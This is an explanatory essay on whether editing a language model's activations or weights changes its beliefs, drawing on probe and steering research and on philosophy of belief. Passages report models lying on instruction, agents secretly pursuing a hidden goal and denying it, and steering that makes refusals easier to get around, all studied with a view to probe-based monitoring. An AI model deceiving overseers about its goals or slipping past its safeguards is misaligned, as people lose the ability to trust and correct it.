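# Whether editing a model's internal representations changes what it believes

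## The parts of a language model and the ways of editing them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model can record or alter those numbers, or change the stored settings that produce them. Researchers who study the insides of models routinely do this to find out what a number does, to correct a fact the model gets wrong, or to plant a false one as an experiment. They often describe the result as a change in what the model "knows" or "believes". Whether that description is right depends partly on how the model works and partly on what belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

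A researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to separate true statements from false ones. Suppose the probe classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true, but classifies it as false after the researcher edits the model's internals. If the model's answers all stayed the same, it would still place the tower in Paris, give directions to it from the Louvre, and correct a user who put it in Rome. It would then be unclear whether the edit had changed the model's belief but not its behavior, or had changed only whatever the probe was detecting.

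### From text to output scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation step by step. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then updates the list at every position in the text. Each layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier positions, so the list at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" can include information from "Eiffel" and "Tower". A feedforward network then transforms the list at each position separately.

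Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the state after the last layer is a plain sum:

final state = embedding + all the attention updates + all the feedforward updates

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running total as a shared channel called the residual stream. A layer "reads from" the stream when it takes the current total as input, and "writes to" it when it adds an update. One fairly small model, described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers that write to a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

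A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights are the parameters set during training, which stay the same from one input to the next. Much of what follows depends on whether an edit changes the activations or the weights.

The last part of the model is the readout, which multiplies the final state by a large matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the final state multiplied by that token's column (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and a token that scores three points higher than another is about twenty times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). Everything the model writes depends on these scores, so an edit halfway through the layers affects the text only through the later layers and the readout.

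### Features, circuits and probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations that both predicts whether some concept is present and causally affects how the model handles that concept. The structure is usually a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation can contain to varying degrees. Researchers look for directions because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things.

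Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component inside the network and sometimes the property that the component represents. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property its content. The safest way to avoid confusion is to use "feature" for the property that the activations encode and "direction" for the numbers that encode it. Nobody doubts that the edit in the Eiffel Tower case altered a vehicle, but there is a dispute over whether it also changed any content.

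A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The usual example is a pair of attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention step. Together, the two heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If an unusual full name has appeared once and the first name comes up again, the pair raises the score of the surname.

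A probe is separate from the model, which never uses it. Researchers train the probe after the model's own training is over, on activations from statements with known labels. The simplest kind has one weight for each number in the activation. Its score is the dot product of the weights and the activation, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, 1, −1), and a truth probe has the weights (1, 2, 1). The score is 2×1 + 1×2 + (−1)×1 = 3. A positive score counts as "true", and the standard conversion turns a score of 3 into a probability of 95%. Subtracting the probe's weights from the activation gives (1, −1, −2), which scores 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so the probe now classifies the activation as "false" with a probability of 95%.

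Suppose also that this is the final state, and that the readout's column for "Paris" minus its column for "Rome" is (2, −1, 0). Paris leads by 3 points both before the edit (4 − 1) and after it (2 + 1). The lead stays the same because the edit moved the activation at right angles to the direction that separates the two cities in the readout. (Real models also rescale the state before the readout, which this example omits.) The Eiffel Tower case is therefore arithmetically consistent, and an activation with thousands of numbers has far more directions that leave the lead unchanged than one with three.

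The example also shows why Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a successful probe. The probe shows that someone can extract the information from the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

### Kinds of edit

Steering means adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. A common method is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference. The weights don't change, so once the researcher stops adding the vector, the model is as it was, except that any text it has already written stays in the conversation as input. Steering can change which statements a model treats as true, as well as its tone. Williams and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which shifting activations along a probe's direction led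 models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

An interchange intervention also acts on activations, but the new values come from another run of the same model. A researcher might record part of the activation for "The Colosseum is in the city of" and use it to replace the corresponding part for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part carries information the model uses to identify the city. Because the change lasts for only one run, the method is more a way to test hypotheses about the model than to control it.

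Targeted weight edits change a model's stored parameters. Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit alter a small number of weight matrices, normally in the feedforward networks, by an amount calculated to make the model give a new answer about one subject. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used AlphaEdit to try to make a model claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Such an edit affects every later conversation until someone undoes it.

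A fact may not have a single location to edit. *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay from the ICLR machine-learning conference's Blogposts, argues that no specific spot in the network holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and that the fact arises from transformations spread across the whole network. Barez and colleagues are more moderate. They say that causal tests do identify components with a strong effect on a given fact, but that a model can hold the same information in many places, and such a component may account for only a small part of the mechanism. If so, a weight edit can succeed on the question it was designed for and leave intact other ways for the model to arrive at "Paris".

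Further training, or finetuning, also changes weights permanently, but nobody chooses which ones. The training algorithm adjusts them in whatever way reduces the model's errors on the new examples. In synthetic document finetuning, those examples are generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

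Telling a model in its instructions that the tower is in Rome changes the model's input, but it is not an edit in any of these senses. The activations change as a result, but the weights don't, and the effect ends with the conversation. Researchers still often include prompting in their comparisons because it is the easiest way to get a model to act on a claim.

### Internals and behaviour

Any comparison of a model before and after some change can find its internals altered or not, and its behaviour altered or not. That gives four combinations:

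- Internals and behaviour both change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. When experimenters edited its internal record of the board, its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.
- Internals change and behaviour stays the same, as in the Eiffel Tower case.
- Internals stay the same and behaviour changes. A model with the same weights answers truthfully under one set of instructions and falsely under another.
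- Neither changes, as when a researcher simply runs the unedited model again.

For the model that lies on instruction, "internals" has to mean weights. The same weights and input produce the same scores, apart from small numerical noise, so without an edit the model's behaviour can change only if the input changes or if the model picks its tokens at random.

In the central case, a model's internals change but its behaviour does not. The closest experiment is by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, using a truth probe that separated true from false statements almost perfectly. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many candidate features, they found the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe and removed them. The probe's reading shifted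 by about 16%, while roughly 94% of the model's true-or-false answers stayed the same. They then removed the probe's whole direction, which left the probe nothing to read at that layer, and about 18% of the answers flipped.

This falls short of the imagined case because the probe's reading moved without reversing, some answers changed, and an answer can stay the same after an edit even as its lead over the alternative shrinks. The experiment also covered only one model at one layer, under a prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly. Even so, about four in five answers did not need the signal the probe was reading at that layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe had found the model's belief and the answers simply followed from it.

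The other combinations help in judging this one. If an edit along a direction changes the model's behaviour in the way the edit's supposed content predicts, as with the board game, there is good reason to think the model uses that direction. A flipped reading along such a direction is then stronger evidence than one along a direction with no observed effect on behaviour. Reruns and arbitrary edits provide a baseline. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features at random, under 1% of the answers flipped and the probe's reading barely moved.

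A model that lies on instruction shows how weak a guide answers can be to what a model believes. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, did this on instruction alone and gave rivals the wrong value about 94% of the time. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals still recovered the true value perfectly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions experiments in which applying a readout to intermediate layers revealed facts that a model had been told to withhold. Since a model can shift its answers without losing track of the truth, the fact that its answers stay the same after an edit does not show that its view of the truth survived.

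In Jayabahu's results, a probe fitted only on the conversations with allies ranked the rival cases almost exactly backwards, scoring 0.019 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The true value and the expected answer are always the same among allies, so the fitting data couldn't show which of them the probe had learned to detect. A reading that flips to "false" may therefore come from a probe that never tracked truth. Even the successful probe may have detected information copied from the prompt rather than anything like a belief, because the prompt in this game states the secret value outright.

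### Why the answer matters in practice

Developers want to use probes to monitor what models take to be true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag statements that a model itself believes to be false. On simulated tasks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second goal, their best probe scored 98.7% on a standard measure of detection, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's actions. In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The probe nearly always distinguished the lie from the true denial. Results like these are the main argument for looking inside models. They also required a working rule for when a model counts as believing something, and the monitor's reliability depends on that rule. If an edit or further training can shift the probe's reading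 without changing what the model believes, the monitor will raise false alarms or miss lies.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to correct a model. Slocum and colleagues argue that controlling what models believe could be a powerful safety tool if models treat the new information as genuine knowledge and don't just repeat it. Their signs of success include a flipped truth probe, use of the claim in related tasks, and resistance to challenge. A developer who checks only the probe could approve an edit that doesn't affect how the model acts. Checking only a fixed list of questions could miss a change that appears when a user asks something else.

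## What it means for behaviour to stay the same

A researcher who reports that an edit left a model's behaviour unchanged usually means the model did about as well as before on some set of questions. But two models can give the same answers throughout a test and still differ on other questions. They can also agree on every possible question and still respond differently to further training. "The same behaviour" can mean at least four things, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

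| Sense | Two models count as the same if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers on a test | they answer a fixed list of questions alike | Run both on the list |
| Same outputs on every input | they assign the same next-token probabilities after every possible text | Prove it, or try every input to a very small network |
| Same response to training | they also stay alike after the same further training | Train copies of both and compare |
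| Same response to internal changes | they also stay alike when someone makes the same change inside each | Match up their parts, change them and compare |

### The same answers on a test

The loosest comparisons use only total scores. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, then call the smaller version equivalent because its accuracy has barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that answers can flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar numbers, so the changes cancel out in the total. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons of this kind. In 145 of them, the original and compressed models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those, the two models got different questions right.

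The same thing happens without compression. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same material in opposite orders, then gave both identical final training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks' accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, but the networks still disagreed on about 3% of images. In a longer run, their internal representations were still measurably different after 50,000 updates of identical training.

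A claim of "no change" also needs a stated tolerance and enough questions to support it. For a tolerance of m, the number of questions required is roughly

n = 6.18 × p / m²

where p is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. (The constant allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring two models equivalent, and gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when their true accuracies are equal.) In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but p was 17.7%. Confirming that they were equal to within two points would have taken about 2,730 problems. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None stated a tolerance in advance, and none released the individual answers behind the claim. The claims may well be true, but readers have no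 way to check them.

Tests of weight edits have a similar weakness. Researchers check an edit's "locality", meaning whether the model's other knowledge survived. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and researchers then ask the model where a colleague at Illinois works. One standard test requires only that the model give "Illinois" a higher probability than "Massachusetts". If the edit cut the probability of "Illinois" from 60% to 5% and left "Massachusetts" at 4%, the model would pass, even though it would now usually give a different answer.

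Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, criticise this test for missing such shifts. They also found that unedited Llama-3-8B agreed with the fixed answer key used in another popular test on only about a third of the questions. They propose comparing the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit. This is a clear improvement, but it still covers only the questions chosen for the test.

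Studies of steering often check even less. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of fluency or general test scores, and two included some check of closely related behaviour. None tested whether that related behaviour held up under unusual or hostile prompts. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, general test scores and refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly held up, but the models became much more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their refusals.

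A broader test would have caught that change, and newer evaluations are broader. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses 11 measures of side effects, including general knowledge, truthfulness and social bias. Each still relies on a fixed sample of prompts, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a side effect can show up only where the affected behaviour has an opportunity to appear. Most of the "no change" results in these reviews therefore show, at best, that behaviour stayed the same on a test. The same is true of Tiwari and colleagues' finding that most of a model's true-or-false answers did not change after their edit.

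### The same outputs on every input

*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) formally defines the stricter idea. Let β(θ) be the complete predictive behaviour of a model with weights θ. Two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent when β(θ) = β(θ′). For a language model, this means that both settings give every possible next token the same probability after every possible text.

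No test can establish that an edit leaves a language model's behaviour unchanged on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Showing this requires either a proof, which is available for some coordinated weight changes that cancel out exactly, or a network small enough for someone to try every input.

The Eiffel Tower arithmetic in the previous section does not meet this standard. The edit preserved one comparison on one input, but the scores of other words could have changed.

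### The same response to further training

Even identical outputs on every input leave something open, as a very small model can show. Suppose the model has to score whether one child is a sibling of another, with a positive score meaning yes. Ana's code is x = (1, 0) and Ben's is y = (0, 1). One version of the model stores a matrix A of four numbers, all free to change in training, and computes

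score(x, y) = xᵀAy

With these codes, the formula picks out a single entry of A. The top-right entry is the score for "Ana is a sibling of Ben", and the bottom-left entry is the score for "Ben is a sibling of Ana". Training has happened to produce a symmetric matrix:

A = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The other version stores a matrix B whose bottom-left entry is fixed at zero. It adds B to its transpose Bᵀ, which is B flipped across the diagonal, and computes

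score(x, y) = xᵀ(B + Bᵀ)y, with B = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

Here B + Bᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which is A. The two versions therefore give the same score for every pair of inputs, so they would answer every question about siblings the same way.

Suppose we then train both versions to output that Ana is not a sibling of Ben, until that score falls from 1 to −1. Training changes each stored number according to how much it affects that score. In the version with A, only the top-right entry affects it, so A becomes [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. The model now outputs that Ana is not Ben's sibling, but still outputs that Ben is Ana's. In the version with B, the top-right entry also falls to −1, but the model uses that entry for both directions, so B + Bᵀ becomes [[0, −1], [−1, 0]] and the model outputs that neither is the other's sibling.

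The example comes from an online essay, *Wittgenstein and ML*, which says that the first model's belief in symmetry is in its learned parameters and the second's is in its architecture. In a comment below the essay, its author adds that black-box behaviour is not enough to tell which kind of belief a model has. The two kinds differ in how the model implements the belief, how it learned it and how the belief might change.

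The example is idealised. As a reader of the essay pointed out, a real network would rarely learn a perfectly symmetric A. The essay's models also include a constant term, which further training could shift for all pairs at once. The contrast is this sharp only because Ana's and Ben's codes are at right angles. If the codes overlap, training A on one direction also moves the score for the reverse direction, by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the codes. At 60 degrees, the reverse score moves a quarter as far.

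Something close to this happens in language models. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on facts about 1,000 invented families. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could work out facts that the training had left out, such as who a child's father was. In one of these successful models, a probe of the form sᵀMo, the same form as the sibling score, could identify how two people were related. Part of one layer was then retrained to change a woman's husband, in 50 trials with different families. The husband changed almost every time in both kinds of model. The successful model usually updated the new husband's wife and children as well, while a model without that structure almost never did. The two models already differed on the omitted facts before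 the edit, so the result supports the mechanism in the sibling example but doesn't reproduce it exactly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came closer to matching outputs. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network that had also been trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean slowly, so imitation was not the cause. Small differences in output may have remained, especially on texts outside the training data. Still, the most natural explanation is that the weights kept something from the earlier Korean training that the outputs no longer showed.

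A researcher can also directly measure how a network responds to further training. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) took snapshots of a one-layer transformer as it learned modular addition, then continued training from each snapshot with and without a brief change to one training setting. Responses varied much more between snapshots than between repeat runs from the same snapshot. But 15 summary measures of the network's internals did not reliably identify snapshots from separate training runs that would respond alike. Their apparent advantage in matching snapshots was 16%, and 30% of placebo comparisons did at least as well. Truong cautions that agreement under one kind of disturbance is only local evidence that two networks are in the same state.

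Models with identical outputs can therefore differ in how they would revise. How much this matters for belief depends on what counts as revision. People usually revise their beliefs in response to new evidence, and a language model can get new evidence from its prompt. Two models with the same outputs on every input will respond identically to anything a user puts in the prompt, including a birth certificate showing that Ana and Ben are unrelated. Their outputs can differ only after someone changes their weights. Readers who think of training as the way a model learns about the world will take that difference seriously, but those who think of it as closer to surgery may not.

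### The same response to internal changes

The strictest standard also requires two models to respond alike to interventions on their internals. The sibling models fail it when the intervention changes their weights. Setting the top-right entry of A to zero removes one direction of the relation, while doing the same to B removes both. They can still pass if the intervention changes only their activations, because both multiply the inputs by the same final matrix. This standard therefore includes sameness under training only if it covers equal-sized changes to corresponding weights, the kind that training makes.

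*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks small enough to check on every input. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Website visitors had bred the first network over many generations by choosing images they liked, until it drew a skull. The researchers then used ordinary training to make a second network draw the same skull, and the two pictures were effectively identical.

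When the researchers varied single weights, the two networks responded very differently. In the first network, changing certain weights altered recognisable features, such as how wide the mouth opened, and the skull usually stayed symmetric. In the second, changing single weights distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to show, but they published the full set and say the examples are typical. The networks are tiny and draw one picture each, so they show that such a gap is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is in language models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which two representations are equivalent judging by outputs alone but give different results under intervention.

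This standard depends on a separate problem, which is how to match the features and circuits of one model to those of another. Without a match, "the same change" inside two models has no clear meaning. A bad match could make two equivalent models look different, and a very flexible matching method could make almost any two look alike.

### Self-reports, reasoning and choices

A model's descriptions of itself, its written reasoning and its choices between options should all count as behaviour, because the model generates them all as text from the same kind of output scores. If an edit leaves behaviour the same on every input, it leaves all three the same. But a test checks only the kinds of output it includes, and an edit can change one kind without changing another.

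Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) by steering four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. To measure choices, they gave the models two gambling games from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for growing rewards and risks losing them. To measure self-report, they used two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to do risky things. They added the same vector at the same strength for the games and the questionnaires, but ran them in separate sessions so that answers in one could not influence the other.

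The researchers built their vectors in nine ways. Some came from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles, some from the model's riskier and safer choices in the games, and some from direct instructions, such as one to flip as many cards as possible. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Clear effects on choices | Clear effects on self-report |
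|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The instructions seemed to affect both self-report and choices, but much of their effect on choices came from surface cues such as large quantities. After the researchers removed those cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. They also combined a vector that changed choices with one that changed self-report. Self-report and choices moved together in 91% of cases when both vectors pointed the same way. When the researchers reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while gambling more.

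Someone who tested only the games would conclude that the personality vectors had left behaviour unchanged, and someone who used only the questionnaires might conclude the same about the vectors built from choices. Researchers who claim that behaviour is unchanged should therefore state which kinds of output they checked. Vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so even the choices did not reflect a single underlying attitude to risk. The study therefore does not show that choices reveal a model's true attitude and self-reports hide it. It also covers only one trait, in single decisions by fairly small models.

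Written reasoning needs separate treatment because the model uses it as input for whatever it writes next. An edit that changes the reasoning but not the final answer has still changed behaviour, and the new reasoning may affect later answers in the same conversation. The reasoning also may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

### A changed answer after the same text

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates both points. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published the experiment in 2025. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They then wrote Claude's reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Claude normally said it was an accident.

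In other runs, the researchers added a steering vector for "bread" while Claude processed the original sentence, before the reply appeared. Claude more often accepted "bread" as its intended answer, and sometimes invented a reason for thinking of the word. A user reading that explanation could not tell that the researchers had chosen the word and inserted the idea.

The researchers tested 50 random sentence-word pairs. They compared the matching vector with no vector and with a vector for a different word, to check that the effect depended on the content of the vector. Adding the matching vector after the reply, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. They also tested whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence, in case the vector had overwritten what Claude had read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and only when the researchers added the vector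 within a certain range of layers.

Researchers dispute whether this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a related experiment, in which models sometimes detect an inserted concept, and examines whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity in their processing. A model that accepts "bread" may likewise be checking only whether the word fits its earlier activations. Either way, the "bread" experiment is relevant to whether behaviour stays the same, because a later answer could depend on internal states that the text does not show.

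The conversation reads the same with or without the inserted vector up to the follow-up question, because the researchers wrote the reply. A test that stopped there would find no change, even though the model was already disposed to answer the next question differently. As with other steering, the change is temporary. If the same text ran again without the vector, Claude would most likely go back to calling "bread" an accident.

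## What belief is, and what each account says about a hidden edit

An edit is hidden if it changes a model's internals but not its behaviour. If we know only that the model's answers on a test stayed the same, the edit may have changed a belief in a way the test didn't cover, and more testing could settle the matter. The case is harder when the outputs stay the same on every possible input. Suppose a researcher makes such an edit to a model whose answers place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and a truth probe that used to classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true now classifies it as false. Two philosophers could agree about every output the model would produce and still disagree about whether it believes the tower is in Paris, because they disagree about what belief is.

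### Three accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state with that content, playing the right role in one's thinking. In the best-known version, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, thinking that Marvin is melancholy means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation with that content (*Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, 1980). Thinking that Sam is melancholy means standing in the same relation to a different representation, and hoping that Marvin is melancholy means standing in a different relation to the first one. Philosophers often picture the belief relation as a "belief box" that holds some representations and not others. The box is a metaphor for how the mind uses a representation, for instance in drawing conclusions and choosing actions, and need not be a place in the brain.

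Fodor also thought that mental representations have a grammar, as sentences do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats this as one of several connected hypotheses. A representationalist can drop it, so the account can apply to a language model whose activations look nothing like sentences.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and a person can likewise have a belief before anything has triggered those dispositions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) uses as its main example the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge for a beer, feel surprised if there isn't one, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single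 tendency is necessary or sufficient. People have the belief to the extent that they fit the whole pattern, and exceptions with a good excuse don't count against them, so a stingy host who keeps quiet about the beer still believes it is there.

Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), mentions only action. People believe that P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want, supposing that P and their other beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so a person's whole pattern of action has to determine both together.

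Interpretationists start from an observer trying to make sense of someone. Donald Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. For Daniel Dennett, a system is a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that Dennett also requires this treatment to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This requirement keeps a thermometer from counting as a believer, since we can explain it without beliefs.

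Interpretationism is close to Stalnaker's dispositionalism. On both accounts, belief depends on facts that someone could in principle observe from outside and doesn't require any particular internal structure.

### Acting, inferring and feeling

Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions count. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to act, dispositions to have conscious experiences such as surprise, and "cognitive" dispositions, such as the tendency to draw a conclusion or form a new intention. A hidden edit doesn't change dispositions to act, but it might change the other two kinds.

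Some of a language model's inferences are also behaviour. If a model writes "the tower is in Paris, so it is in France", an edit that stopped it from writing this wouldn't be hidden. Other inferential steps happen between layers. Suppose a model normally gets from "Paris" to "France" in its middle layers, and an edit breaks that step, but a second route still supplies "France". The model's outputs stay the same, but it has lost a disposition to make that internal transition.

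Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper leaves some room for counting this as a loss, because it doesn't try to define cognitive dispositions in other terms. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (Schwitzgebel 2025) does, treating cognitive states as placeholders in a network of definitions that ultimately rests on behaviour and conscious experience. On this account, low-level architecture doesn't count, so the broken step makes no difference to belief unless it changes what the model would do or feel.

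It is less clear that definitions of this kind lead to that result. Roughly, they require a system to have internal states that are causally related in certain ways to one another, to behaviour and to experience. Two systems could produce identical outputs even if only one of them had such states. So someone who accepted these definitions could still care about the broken step, though probably only if the edit broke a great many such steps.

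Schwitzgebel also thinks a being with no conscious experiences could be at best a borderline believer, and he reports a scientific consensus that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He therefore proposes the term "belief*" for what a system can have without experience. A language model has the belief* that the tower is in Paris if it would consistently say so when asked, rely on the claim where it is relevant, rarely deny it, draw the obvious conclusions, and keep doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. An edit that doesn't affect any of the model's outputs therefore doesn't change what it believes*. If a model did have experiences, an edit might change them without changing its outputs. On Schwitzgebel's account, that could be a partial change of belief, though nobody knows how to check whether it has happened.

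### Two arguments about the same edit

The argument that a hidden edit changes no belief runs as follows:

1. A system's dispositions settle what it believes.
2. A hidden edit leaves those dispositions as they were.
3. So a hidden edit leaves the system's beliefs as they were.

The argument that it can change a belief starts from a different premise:

1. To believe something is to have an internal state with that content, playing the role of a belief.
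2. A hidden edit can remove that state or change its content.
3. So a hidden edit can change what a system believes.

Each conclusion follows from its premises, so the dispute is about the premises.

The second premise of the first argument is often false in real experiments, because a test triggers only some of a model's dispositions. The premise is much more likely to be true when outputs stay the same on every input, although the model might still respond differently to further training. A dispositionalist could reply that a glass is fragile because of how it would respond to a blow, whatever would happen if someone changed its chemistry. This reply works only if training a model is more like changing a glass's chemistry than like teaching someone.

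Schwitzgebel defends the first premise with two imaginary cases. In the first, an alien recoils from plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them, but its internal workings are as different from ours as possible. Most people would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. In the second, a creature has internal workings just like ours but shows none of these reactions, and most people would deny that it has the belief. Schwitzgebel also argues on practical grounds that if we reserved "belief" for creatures with our architecture, we would soon need another word for what the alien and the human have in common, and we would use that word far more often.

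The second case is directly relevant to the edited model. Its probe reading is "false", but the model is still disposed in every way to treat the tower as being in Paris, so on Schwitzgebel's view it would be strange to say that the model had stopped believing the tower is there. The practical argument is weaker for language models than for people. We usually care about a friend's beliefs because we want to know what the friend will do, feel and conclude. A developer who plans to retrain a model also has reason to care about internal differences that don't show in its present outputs.

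The second argument's first premise fits the way people explain one another. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) gives the example of Inspector Clouseau, who knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler's story is a lie. We naturally suppose that Clouseau might have caught the lie using only the first belief, which is easy to understand if the two beliefs are separate internal states.

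But the premise is hard to reconcile with the number of beliefs that people have. Schwitzgebel believes that there are fewer than 10 planets, fewer than 11, fewer than 12 and so on, and it is hard to see how a mind could store a representation for each. The premise also doesn't easily explain how people can half believe something. In Schwitzgebel's example, Geraldine sincerely tells a friend that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute his claim that his account has an advantage over representationalism.

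A representationalist can answer the planets problem by distinguishing stored beliefs from ones that a system works out when it needs them. Given that distinction, a hidden edit could matter. For example, a model might store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and also that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. If an edit removes the first fact, the model now works it out from the other two whenever someone asks. The representationalist could say that the model has lost a stored belief and kept only the means of working it out, while the dispositionalist would say that the model's beliefs have not changed.

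In practice, though, such an edit probably wouldn't stay hidden. A user could ask the model to suppose that the Champ de Mars is in Lyon and then ask where the tower is. The model that stores the tower's location separately might still answer Paris, while the one that works it out would more likely answer Lyon. Many of the internal differences that representationalists care about would show up this way on some input. Representationalists and dispositionalists disagree most about edits that don't change the output for any input, and for those edits the second premise depends on what gives an internal state its content.

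### How an internal state gets its content

Representationalists have several theories of content, and a simple edit can show how they differ. Suppose one pattern of activation, u, appears in the middle of a model whenever it processes text about something in Paris, and later layers respond to u by raising the score of "Paris". Another pattern, v, does the same for Rome. A researcher swaps the two patterns everywhere the model writes or reads them. Text about the Eiffel Tower now produces v, and later layers respond to v by raising the score of "Paris". The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same. However, a probe fitted before the swap will now give the reading for Rome when the text is about the Eiffel Tower.

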